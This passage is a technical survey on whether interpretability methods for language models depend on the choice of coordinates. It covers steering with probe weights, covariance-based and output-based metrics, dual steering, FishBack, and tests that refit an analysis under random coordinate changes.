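A higher label should raise the output, but adding the original probe weights to the activation lowers it. The probe has a weight of −1 on x₁ to cancel the copy of x₁ inside x₂. This helps it read the label, but adding that weight to the activation lowers the output by changing x₁, which has nothing to do with the label.

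### No rule converts weights into a displacement on its own

Yao and colleagues prove that this problem has no general fix. Suppose a rule F turns probe weights into a displacement using nothing but the weights. To pass the test for linear maps, it must satisfy

F(A⁻ᵀw) = A F(w) for every invertible A.

Some maps leave the weights unchanged, so that A⁻ᵀw = w. For those maps the condition becomes F(w) = A F(w), so the displacement must also stay unchanged.

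Take w = (0, 1), which reads the second coordinate, and write F(w) = (a, b). Doubling the first coordinate doesn't affect the readout, but it turns (a, b) into (2a, b), so a must be 0. Adding the second coordinate to the first doesn't affect the readout either, but it turns (0, b) into (b, b), so b must also be 0, and the displacement F(w) is zero. A change of coordinates can turn any nonzero weights into (0, 1), so F gives zero for all of them. The same argument works in higher dimensions.

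In one dimension, a probe's weight w determines a steering displacement without a metric. The rule F(w) = 1/w gives the displacement that raises the readout by one. If the activation is multiplied by a, the weight becomes w/a and the rule gives a/w, so the displacement is also multiplied by a. In two dimensions, a whole line of displacements raises the readout by one, and the weights don't determine which to use.

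### What a metric adds

A metric settles the choice. Let a positive-definite matrix M define the squared length of a displacement δ as δᵀMδ. Among all displacements that raise the readout by ρ, the shortest is

δ = ρ M⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w).

For the lengths to stay the same in new coordinates, M must become A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹. Then

M′⁻¹w′ = AM⁻¹Aᵀ · A⁻ᵀw = A(M⁻¹w),

so M⁻¹w is a proper displacement. Any metric that changes with the coordinates in this way will do, and choosing one means deciding which side effects count as small.

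Steering by adding the probe weights w amounts to using M = I in whatever coordinates the activations have. Yao and colleagues show that a fixed inner product makes the conversion from weights to steering vector equivariant only under isometries, or under similarities if only the direction matters. In an RMSNorm residual stream with the gains folded in, probe weights therefore give a consistent direction, but their length changes by the wrong factor when the stream is rescaled. Inside attention heads, where ITI intervenes, even the direction depends on the coordinates.

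### The covariance of the activations

Neuroscientists met the same problem when using linear classifiers to read brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call a readout's weights a filter and the way its signal appears in the measurements a pattern. In one example, nearly the same as the running example, one sensor picks up a signal plus a heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), even though the second sensor contains none of the signal. In another example, the optimal classifier gives a channel with no class information twice the weight of the channel that has it.

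To get the pattern from the filter, multiply by the covariance matrix Σ of the data and divide by the variance of the readout:

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Haufe and colleagues prove that this is the only pattern whose residual is uncorrelated with the readout. Since Σ becomes AΣAᵀ under a change of coordinates, Σw becomes AΣw, as a displacement should. The metric is M = Σ⁻¹, under which a displacement is short if the activations vary a lot in that direction. Dividing by wᵀΣw makes wᵀa equal to 1, so adding the pattern a raises the readout by exactly 1.

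In the running example Σ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so Σw = (0, 1), and the readout has variance 1. The pattern is therefore (0, 1), which raises the label without changing x₁. In the alternative coordinates Σ is the identity, so the pattern equals the weights, (0, 1), and gives the same displacement.

Haufe and colleagues also tested the distinction on brain recordings from a resting person with 59 electrodes on the scalp. They extracted five rhythmic components and measured how well a single electrical source in the brain could produce each component's pattern and filter. The correlation with the best-fitting source was between 0.96 and 0.98 for the patterns and between 0.27 and 0.56 for the filters. The correction is still in use. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to magnetic recordings.

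An unpenalized least-squares fit, the simplest probe, gives the same readout as LEACE, w = Σ⁻¹c, so the correction gives Σw = c. For a label with two values, c is a multiple of the difference between the class averages, so a researcher can get the same steering direction by subtracting those averages, without training a probe.

Other probes can give a different result, but the conversion can't correct weights that already depend on the coordinates. Suppose the least-squares fit in the running example includes a penalty that adds the identity to Σ. The weights are then (−0.2, 0.4), and multiplying them by Σ gives the displacement (0.2, 0.6). Repeating both steps in the alternative coordinates gives the displacement (0, 0.5), which is also (0, 0.5) in the original coordinates. The two displacements point in different directions.

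The pattern, like the direction that LEACE removes, also includes whatever tends to occur with the concept. In the dataset where x₁ and z agree three quarters of the time, adding the pattern raises the output by 4.5, but only 2 of that comes from the label. Haufe and colleagues say that their method can't separate correlated processes.

### The causal inner product

A metric can also come from how the model uses its last representation. A token's score is γᵀh, where γ is the token's learned output vector, so output vectors transform the same way probe weights do when the coordinates change.

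Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, build a "causal inner product" from the covariance of the output vectors γ, weighting every token in the vocabulary equally. The corresponding metric on displacements is M = Cov(γ), so δᵀMδ is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the changes in token scores caused by a displacement δ. Under a change of coordinates A, Cov(γ) becomes A⁻ᵀCov(γ)A⁻¹, so Cov(γ)⁻¹w transforms as a displacement when w is a vector of probe weights. Adding the same vector to every γ leaves the token probabilities unchanged, and it leaves the covariance unchanged too, as it should.

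Suppose the running example has a vocabulary of three words, with output vectors (0, 0) for "father", (−1, 1) for "mother" and (1, 0) for "friend". The probe (−1, 1) then gives the log-odds of "mother" against "father". The covariance matrix of the three vectors has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/9). Multiplying the probe by the inverse of this matrix gives (3, 9), which points in the direction (1, 3).

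Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently of each other should be at right angles. Park, Choe and Veitch used the inner product for steering, but they also took these right angles as evidence about how models organize concepts. Yao and colleagues report an objection by Golechha and colleagues that nearly right angles are common anyway in a space with many dimensions, and that whitening alone can produce them.

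In the running example, the activations (1, 2) and (1, 0) are 63 degrees apart. Whitening them with the average of their own outer products makes the angle exactly 90 degrees. The same procedure makes any n linearly independent vectors in n dimensions orthogonal to each other, whatever they represent. A vocabulary has many more tokens than a model has dimensions, so the effect isn't exact there, but a researcher still has to show that the angles between concepts are closer to 90 degrees than whitening would make them for unrelated vectors. This objection applies only to using the angles as evidence, and Cov(γ)⁻¹w is still a valid displacement for steering.

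### Dual steering

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem with the causal inner product. The inner product works with token scores, but the probabilities are what matter, and each token's probability also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Their method, dual steering, weights each token by its current probability.

Let φ(h) be the average output vector under the model's prediction at h. Being an average of output vectors, φ transforms as probe weights do, so adding w to it is legitimate. Dual steering moves the activation to a point where

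φ(h_new) = φ(h) + tw.

The derivative of φ with respect to h is Cov(γ | h), the covariance of the output vectors weighted by the current probabilities. A short step δ therefore solves

Cov(γ | h) δ = εw.

With three words, moving the average along the probe moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged, because the probe is the output vector of "mother" minus that of "father".

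At the activation (−0.69, −1.39), the probabilities are 1/2 for "father" and 1/4 for each of the others. The table compares steps that raise the probe's readout by the same amount. The three middle columns give the rate at which each probability changes. The last column gives the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, as a multiple of the smallest value possible for such a step.

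| Step | Direction | "father" | "mother" | "friend" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, original coordinates | (−1, 1) | −0.13 | +0.44 | −0.31 | 1.78 |
| Probe weights, alternative coordinates | (0, 2) | −0.25 | +0.38 | −0.13 | 1.13 |
| Causal inner product | (1, 3) | −0.38 | +0.31 | +0.06 | 1.03 |
| Dual steering | (0.67, 2.67) | −0.33 | +0.33 | 0 | 1 |

The covariance of the running example's activations gives the same step as the second row. Adding the probe in the original coordinates raises the probability of "mother" mostly by lowering that of "friend", which is unrelated to the concept.

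### The theorem and what it assumes

Park and colleagues assume that the probability of the concept is a logistic function of the probe, σ(wᵀh + b), for every possible activation h. For a target readout c, let ĥ be the activation with wᵀĥ = c whose predictions P are closest to the original predictions P₀, measured by KL(P₀ ‖ P). If ĥ exists, then φ(ĥ) = φ(h₀) + tw for some t.

The proof uses the gradient of KL(P₀ ‖ P) with respect to h, which is φ(h) − φ(h₀). At the minimum, this gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps the readout fixed, so it is a multiple of w.

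The rest of the theorem concerns side effects. For a concept such as verb form, the tokens come in pairs like "run" and "runs". The distribution is factorizable if every pair splits its probability in the same proportion. The off-target distribution counts each pair as a single item and each unpaired token as another. Under factorization,

KL(P₀ ‖ P) = m · KL(concept) + KL(off-target),

where m is the total probability of the pairs before steering. Fixing the readout fixes the concept term, and m doesn't depend on where the activation ends up. The point that changes the predictions least is therefore also the point that changes the off-target distribution least.

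The argument fails if the two distributions in the KL divergence are swapped. The weight on the concept term is then the total probability of the pairs after steering, so moving probability out of the pairs can lower the total divergence. Park and colleagues use this to explain why ordinary steering, which they call Euclidean, tends to shift probability to unrelated words.

Neither assumption holds exactly in practice. When Park and colleagues steered real models, the steered activations usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural activations with the same readout did. They still found a benefit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one for a trained probe.

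### Where the dot product comes back in

The exact step is equivariant under all invertible linear maps, because Cov(γ | h) transforms as a metric. The algorithm that Park and colleagues run is not. When a model is confident, nearly all the probability is on a few tokens, and the covariance has almost no spread in most directions. If a model is considering only "father" and "uncle", no short step can move the average toward "mother". The algorithm therefore solves

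(Cov(γ | h) + κI) δ = w

and scales each step to a fixed length. The added identity matrix is a hidden dot product, like the shrinkage term in LEACE.

In the three-word example, the exact direction is (0.25, 1). With κ = 0.1, it becomes (−0.11, 1) when computed in the original coordinates, and (0.18, 1) when computed in the alternative coordinates and converted back. As κ grows, the step approaches the plain probe weights.

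The experiments used a small κ, 0.005, but its effect depends on how large the covariance is. The identity term matters most where the covariance is nearly singular, and in the paper's measurements the first few steps point away from the intended direction for this reason. The fixed step length does less harm because, when steps are short, it changes how fast the activation moves along its path but hardly changes the path.

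### Tests on a language model and an image model

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the last layer of Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. For Gemma they changed verb forms and switched English words to French, using more than 300 token pairs and contexts from ordinary web text. For MetaCLIP-2 the images played the part of tokens, and the concepts included colors, shapes and swaps such as carrot to broccoli. They compared dual with ordinary steering at equal probability of the target concept, using three measures of side effects:

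- the total probability of the paired tokens, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering
- the change in the ranking of off-target items, weighted toward the likely ones

Dual steering did better overall on all three. In one example, Gemma's likely next word after "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" was a verb such as "maintain". Ordinary steering toward "maintains" gave a good deal of probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly between the verb forms. In another example, the caption was for a photo of one cat, and ordinary steering toward "dog" made a picture of a cat and a dog together the top-ranked image for part of the path.

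Ordinary steering sometimes preserved the off-target distribution equally well. This happened when the total probability of the pairs stayed roughly constant, and it was common with the difference between average activations, one of the two directions tested. Even then, the ranking of off-target items could shift.

How the two kinds of vector transform suggests why that direction did well. A difference between average activations is already a displacement, so it can be added to an activation without confusing the two kinds. The difference between average values of φ transforms as probe weights do, so ordinary steering with it makes the error that dual steering was designed to avoid. Park and colleagues made the opposite substitution when they used the difference between average activations in dual steering, which treats a displacement as a probe. The comparison between the methods is cleanest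 for the φ direction.

### Carrying the output metric back to inner layers

Most steering happens well before the last layer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the idea to those layers. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the last representation with respect to an inner activation h, and let H be Cov(γ | h) at the last layer. For a small displacement δ, the predictions change by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀGδ, where

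G = JᵀHJ.

A probe w on the last representation becomes q = Jᵀw at the inner layer. The step that raises the probe's readout with the least change in predictions is a multiple of G⁻¹q. At the last layer, J is the identity, and this is the dual steering step.

A change of inner coordinates turns J into JA⁻¹, so G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, q becomes A⁻ᵀq, and G⁻¹q becomes AG⁻¹q. If G is invertible, following G⁻¹q in very short steps passes the test even for smooth curved maps, which adding a fixed vector can't do, because the derivatives in J account for the map's local slope.

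The implementation of FishBack again departs from the formula. Wang and colleagues add a multiple of the identity to G, set to the median of G's positive eigenvalues. The result is the same if the activations are rescaled uniformly, but not if some directions are stretched more than others. They also found that the solved direction sometimes made too little progress on the concept, so they keep only its component perpendicular to q and combine that with q in fixed proportions.

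That last step puts the raw probe weights back into the displacement. In the three-word example, with the proportions used for the larger models, it gives the direction (0.27, 1) when carried out in the original coordinates and (0.63, 1) when carried out in the alternative ones. This dependence on coordinates would matter inside an attention head, but it doesn't undermine the experiments' results, because they all steer the residual stream, where rotations and uniform scaling are the only coordinate changes to worry about.

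### FishBack's results

Wang and colleagues tested three verb-form concepts on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They steered each context until the target form had 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pairs' total probability, and compared side effects at each level. The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favor FishBack. It covers all four layers tested in GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the other two models.

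| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (average difference) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation Addition (one pair of prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI (probe) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Adding q itself | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five existing methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The other two methods, ReFT and Representation Surgery, had medians between 1.93 and 2.75. The row for adding q is the most useful because that method keeps the probe and the rest of the procedure and drops only the metric's correction. FishBack had the smaller side effect in 70 to 87 percent of those cases.

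A shortcut is to take H from the last layer and use it at an inner layer without J. This passes the test in the residual stream, where all layers share one rotation, but a metric can transform correctly and still measure the wrong thing, and the shortcut worked worse than FishBack. Its off-target divergence was 1.35 to 2.72 times FishBack's on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B it reached all the targets too rarely for a comparison.

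The measure of side effects can't detect probability moving from the pairs to other words, because it covers only the tokens outside the pairs and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Wang and colleagues argue that it captures most of the off-target change because the paired tokens carry little of the probability. But they selected contexts in which the three most likely tokens all belonged to pairs and together had at least 70 percent of the probability. The total probability of the pairs, the first of the measures used for dual steering, would have detected probability moving out of them.

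The comparisons also include only cases where both methods reached the target. On Qwen3-8B, adding q reached 23 to 36 percent of targets and FishBack reached 68 to 75 percent, so the column for that model covers a minority of cases. On the other two models, both methods reached more than 90 percent.

In the deepest layers tested on the two larger models, about three quarters of the way through, the advantage over adding q was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to G becoming more even across directions, which leaves less for a metric to correct. That fits Qwen3-8B, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue they kept fell from about 18,000 in the middle layer to 2,900 in the deepest. But in Llama-3-8B the number of significant comparisons fell from 10 of 18 to 1 of 18 between those layers while the ratio barely changed, from 4,000 to 3,900, which doesn't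 fit their explanation.

### Probes against differences between averages

Both studies allow a rough comparison between adding probe weights and adding a difference between averages. In the FishBack experiments, CAA, which adds a difference between averages, came closer to FishBack on all three models than ITI, which adds probe weights. The two ratios come from partly different sets of cases, since each method failed to reach some targets, and the methods differ in more than the vector. The dual steering experiments used the same model, contexts and procedure for both directions, and only the difference between activations often preserved the off-target distribution under plain addition.

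Both results favor the difference between class averages, which also needs no metric. Converting a probe is worthwhile when there are no class averages to subtract, such as when someone else has published only the weights. Multiplying the weights once by the covariance of a sample of ordinary activations is then enough to turn them into a displacement. The output-based metrics need derivatives or repeated solves for every input, but they give control over side effects on the predictions.

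## Checking a whole analysis for dependence on coordinates

To find out whether an analysis depends on coordinates, we can run all of it in two coordinate systems and compare the results. Deriving how the formula transforms may not be enough, because the code often does more than the formula. For example, the formulas behind LEACE and FishBack give the same intervention in every linear coordinate system, but their usual implementations add a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the intervention depend on the coordinates.

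### The transform-and-refit test

This version of the test leaves the model's weights alone:

1. Collect activations at the site and divide them into a fitting set and a test set. Run the analysis as usual, which gives an edit f. Save the edited test activations f(h) and the model's outputs.
2. Draw a random map T(h) = Ah + t from the group of coordinate changes under test.
3. Apply T to the fitting set and refit the entire recipe on the result, starting with the preprocessing. Keep the settings and random seeds the same. This gives a second edit, f′.
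4. Run the model on the test inputs. At the site, convert each activation to the new coordinates, apply f′, and convert the result back: g(h) = T⁻¹(f′(T(h))). The later layers continue from g(h) with their original weights.
5. Compare g(h) with f(h), and the outputs with those from the first run.
6. Repeat with several maps, and again with maps that only rotate.

A simple measure of discrepancy compares the disagreement with the size of the edit itself:

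D = √( average |g(h) − f(h)|² / average |f(h) − h|² ).

D is 0 when the two edits are the same, and 1 when they differ by as much as the original edit changed the activations. In the running example, projecting out (0, 2) in the original coordinates and in (x₁, x₂ − x₁) gives D = 0.71, and the outputs differ by 2 on every input, whereas LEACE gives D = 0.

D uses the dot product to measure lengths, so its size depends on the coordinates, although whether it is zero does not. Measuring both lengths with the inverse covariance of the activations instead removes this dependence. The outputs need a separate comparison because later layers may suppress a large difference between two edits or amplify a small one.

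Some recipes also use gradients or output vectors, which transform like probe weights, so step 3 must multiply them by A⁻ᵀ. For gradients, we can insert T⁻¹ into the network as an extra layer and use the software to differentiate with respect to the new coordinates. A recipe that reads the weights directly, such as pruning by weight size, needs a model whose weights have been rewritten for the new coordinates.

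Leaving the weights alone lets us test maps that the architecture doesn't allow, such as uneven stretching of the residual stream, and avoids mistakes in rewriting the weights. When Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of TinyLlama without converting the biases that write to the stream, the output scores changed by 10.1, whereas a correct relabelling had almost no effect.

### Choosing the maps

One way to draw a random rotation or reflection Q is to fill a square matrix with independent Gaussian numbers, compute its QR factorization, and flip the sign of each column of Q where the triangular factor has a negative diagonal entry. For a general linear map, one can use A = Q₁SQ₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ are drawn this way and S is a diagonal matrix of positive stretches. The condition number of A is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, and about 10 is a reasonable starting value.

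The change of coordinates needs a large enough condition number to reveal a dependence on angles. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, varied the condition number in a small image classifier while keeping the predictions identical. Cosines between activations didn't change at a condition number of 1, where the change of coordinates is a rotation, but about 37 percent of activations had a different nearest neighbor at 20.

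Rounding errors can also grow by a factor of up to the condition number. The 16-bit format bf16, common in language models, can round a number by up to 0.4 percent, so a condition number of 10 could turn that into an error of 4 percent.

Rounding can matter even when a change of coordinates stretches every direction equally. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) studied a readout based on the average derivatives of the final activation with respect to an earlier one. As a check, he rewrote the same 9-billion-parameter model in an equivalent form, with the residual stream's values doubled from layer 20 onward. In 32-bit arithmetic, no output score changed by more than 0.000014, and the readout changed by at most 0.000004. The average diagonal entry of the derivative matrix at layer 19 exactly doubled, as the algebra predicts. In bf16, the same construction drifted by about 3 percent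 from rounding alone.

A discrepancy of a few percent in bf16 is weak evidence that an analysis depends on coordinates. It is better to run the test in 32-bit arithmetic and measure the noise directly by applying T and then T⁻¹ with no edit in between. If the analysis involves randomness, rerunning it in the original coordinates with a new seed gives a second baseline.

Simpler maps help to locate the cause of a discrepancy:

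| Map | What the recipe depends on if the result changes |
|---|---|
| Shift only | The origin |
| Uniform scaling only | Absolute length |
| Rotation only | The individual axes |
| Uneven stretching, when the result passes the three tests above | Angles or relative lengths |

The rotation-only run is the most useful control. Rotations preserve the dot product, so a recipe that depends only on the dot product should show no discrepancy beyond rounding error. A larger discrepancy means that either the recipe uses the individual axes or the conversion code has a bug.

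### Why the whole analysis has to be tested

Most analyses have several stages. Write T·x for an object x expressed in the new coordinates, and suppose that two stages F₁ and F₂ each pass the test for T. Then

F₂(F₁(T·D)) = F₂(T·F₁(D)) = T·F₂(F₁(D)),

so the two stages together pass as well. Yao and colleagues prove this for any number of stages. The practical rule they draw is that the most restrictive stage limits the analysis. For example, a researcher might estimate a direction from class averages, compare it with another by cosine, and then set its length to 1. The first stage passes for affine maps, the second for similarities and the third for isometries, so only isometries are guaranteed for the whole.

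The rule is sufficient but not necessary. A whole analysis can be unaffected by a change of coordinates even when one of its stages is affected, so checking the stages one at a time can wrongly reject it. For example, the cosine between two activations changes when the origin moves, but centering the activations first removes the shift. Similarly, LEACE uses an orthogonal projection, which depends on the dot product, but whitening before the projection and reversing it afterward makes the full edit equivariant.

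An analysis may still depend on coordinates when its last stage doesn't, because an earlier stage can introduce the dependence. SVCCA, a method for comparing the representations of two networks, first drops directions with little variance and then computes canonical correlations. An affine change of coordinates doesn't affect the canonical correlations themselves, but it can change which directions are dropped. In the running example, the first principal component has 87 percent of the variance, so a rule that keeps 85 percent of the variance keeps one dimension. In the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁), each dimension has half the variance, so the same rule keeps both.

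Two interventions can also use the same estimate but depend on coordinates in different ways. Yao and colleagues point to work by Arditi and colleagues on a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests. Arditi and colleagues added the difference between class averages at its original length, and separately projected out its direction. Both interventions worked, and together they served as evidence for a single refusal direction. The addition is the same in all affine coordinates but the projection isn't, so a claim that rests on both must be limited to the smaller group of coordinate changes that preserve the projection.

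### Where a metric enters unnoticed

Standard preprocessing and fitting steps often use a dot product that the paper never mentions. The table shows the largest group of coordinate changes compatible with each step and how a failure appears in the test.

| Step | Largest group | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| L2-regularized probe | Isometries | Uniform scaling is enough to change the result; D shrinks as the penalty does |
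| Principal components | Similarities | D under stretching doesn't shrink with more data |
| Singular-value cutoff | Similarities if relative to the spectrum, isometries if absolute | The number of dimensions kept jumps for some maps |
| Covariance shrinkage | Similarities if the added term scales with total variance, isometries if it is fixed | D shrinks as the sample grows and the shrinkage weight falls |
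| Clipping activations to a fixed length | Rotations and reflections about the origin | Only some inputs change |
| Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction loss | Isometries | The learned features differ more than between two random seeds |

D averages over inputs, so it can be small even when a coordinate-dependent clipping rule affects one input in a hundred. It is therefore useful to record the largest individual discrepancies too. In the running example, clipping to a maximum length of 2 shortens the activation (1, 2), whose length is 2.24. In the alternative coordinates, the same activation is (1, 1), whose length is 1.41, so clipping does not change it.

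A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation h from a few learned features, giving ĥ. As Yao and colleagues explain, its encoder and decoder can be adjusted to compensate for any affine change of coordinates, leaving the feature values unchanged. But the reconstruction error becomes A(h − ĥ), where A is the linear part of the change, and training minimizes the ordinary squared length of this error. Stretching a direction therefore makes errors along it count more in the loss, and a retrained autoencoder may use more of its features to represent that direction. Training also depends on the choice of axes because the usual optimizer, Adam, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

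Whitening the activations before training replaces this hidden metric with one that comes from the data. According to *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), whitening was a standard step in older sparse-coding work and keeps training from favoring high-variance directions, but modern autoencoders rarely use it. If the same activations are expressed in two different linear coordinate systems, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation or reflection, as in LEACE. Subtracting the mean first also removes any shift between them.

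### What such checks have found

The published checks mostly concern measurements and pruning rules, but the same logic applies to interventions. Most of them involve rewriting the weights, so the first step must be to confirm that the rewritten model gives the same outputs.

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested parallel analysis, a way to decide how many principal components to keep. The method shuffles each coordinate's values separately across tokens, which removes most of the correlation between coordinates, and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled data. A rotation preserves the components' variances but changes the variances of the individual coordinates, and therefore the shuffled data used for comparison.

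In the running example, the components have variances of 2.62 and 0.38, while x₁ and x₂ have variances of 1 and 2, so the first component has more variance than either coordinate. After a rotation that aligns the axes with the components, the coordinates also have variances of 2.62 and 0.38. The shuffled data then match the real data on average, and no component stands out.

Karasan used the selected components to judge whether a retrieved text contained the evidence for an answer. Across five small language models and three sets of questions, allowed changes of coordinates altered the number of components for a median of 79 percent of texts and the final judgment for 26 percent. Changing only the random seed altered none of 1,200 judgments. The full procedure also standardizes each coordinate, a step that depends on the choice of axes. Without that step, the number of components still changed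 for 1,141 of 1,200 texts.

Karasan kept the decision threshold from the original coordinates. A full refit would choose a new threshold, which might recover some of the changed judgments but not all of them, because for a median of 10 percent of questions the change of coordinates reversed the order of the two texts being compared, one with the evidence and one without, and no threshold can correct that. Two scores built from dot products between activations changed by less than one part in ten million and separated the texts about as well.

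Gradients are often used to rank attention heads because they take much less computation than ablating each head. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied a head's query weights by c and divided its key weights by c. This leaves the attention scores unchanged but divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. Kim made similar changes to the value and output weights. In the median of 66 comparisons, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three. Ranking by ablation gave the same top three every time.

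The largest effect was in ELECTRA, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from each of two equivalent versions of the model. Although 18 of the removed heads were the same in both, one pruned model scored 50.92 percent and the other 94.84 percent. Equalizing the sizes of the paired weight matrices before computing gradients made the two lists of heads identical, though Kim notes that a list can be the same for both versions and still be a poor choice of heads to remove.

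Kim recommends trying factors from 0.5 to 2 first, then wider ranges. He treats a failure in the first range as the most serious, because ordinary models already contain unequal scales. But equalizing the public models he examined took factors of only 0.84 to 1.08, so even the first range is much wider than the differences he found. A failure there shows that the function doesn't determine the rankings, but not how often two researchers would disagree in practice.

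In a third check, the intervention doesn't depend on coordinates, but the choice of what to intervene on does. Variance-based pruning selects the neurons whose activations vary least and replaces each activation with its mean. Mean replacement doesn't depend on a neuron's scale, but the variance used to select the neuron does. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, multiplied the neurons of a small ReLU image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and divided their outgoing weights by the same factors. Pruning then kept half the neurons in both the original and the rescaled network. The neurons kept in both networks, as a share of those kept in either, came to 0.346, compared with about 0.333 for random selection.

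Multiplying each variance by the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weights removes the dependence on scale, because the scale factors cancel. With this score, the two versions kept the same neurons. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the running example are neurons that we can rescale. Their variances are 1 and 2, so variance-based pruning removes x₁. If we double x₁ and halve its outgoing weight, its variance becomes 4 and the method removes x₂ instead. The corrected scores are 9 and 8 both before and after rescaling, so pruning by them removes x₂ in both cases.

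The corrected score may not produce a better pruned model. In a separate experiment on an image transformer, Asiaee found that every pruning method, including random pruning, came within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy after fine-tuning. The choice of score matters more when a researcher uses the surviving neurons as evidence of how the network works.

### The largest group for each intervention

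The next table collects the results derived for each intervention in the earlier sections. "Largest" means the largest of the groups considered there.

| Intervention | Largest group | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled values; optimal constants | All invertible maps | The model's own activations and outputs |
| Mean replacement; steering with an unnormalized difference between averages; LEACE with a full-rank covariance | Affine maps | Averages |
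| Zero replacement | Linear maps | The origin |
| Orthogonal projection, centered | Similarities | Right angles |
| Orthogonal projection, uncentered | Similarities without a shift | Right angles and the origin |
| Adding raw probe weights; adding a unit-length vector | Isometries | Absolute length |
| Mean ablation of a single coordinate | Reordering, rescaling and shifting the axes | The individual axes |

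The entries assume that the random draw for resampling does not depend on the coordinates, that the optimal constant is unique, and that the direction to project out transforms as a displacement.

An intervention suits a site if its group includes every change of coordinates allowed there. In an RMSNorm residual stream with the gains folded in, the interventions in the first five rows meet this condition. For attention values with biases, only those in the first two rows do. The group in the last row doesn't fit into the nested order of the others because it allows uneven stretching but no general rotation. Single-coordinate mean ablation is therefore a reasonable choice for ReLU neurons but a poor one for the residual stream.

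### What a paper should state

Yao and colleagues ask researchers to name the place where they read the activations and to check the symmetry of the complete analysis. They don't require the language of group theory, as long as readers can recover the choices without studying the code. For an intervention, four facts are enough:

- the site, including whether the normalization gains are folded into the next weights
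- the group of coordinate changes under which the claim should hold
- the metric, including any that enters through a penalty, a cutoff or a unit length
- the reference data behind every average, covariance and resampled value

For a LEACE experiment, this might take two sentences: "We edit the residual stream after layer 12, with the gains folded in, and expect our results to hold under rotations and uniform scaling. We estimate the mean and covariance from two million tokens of encyclopedia text and shrink the covariance toward a multiple of the identity with weight 0.01."
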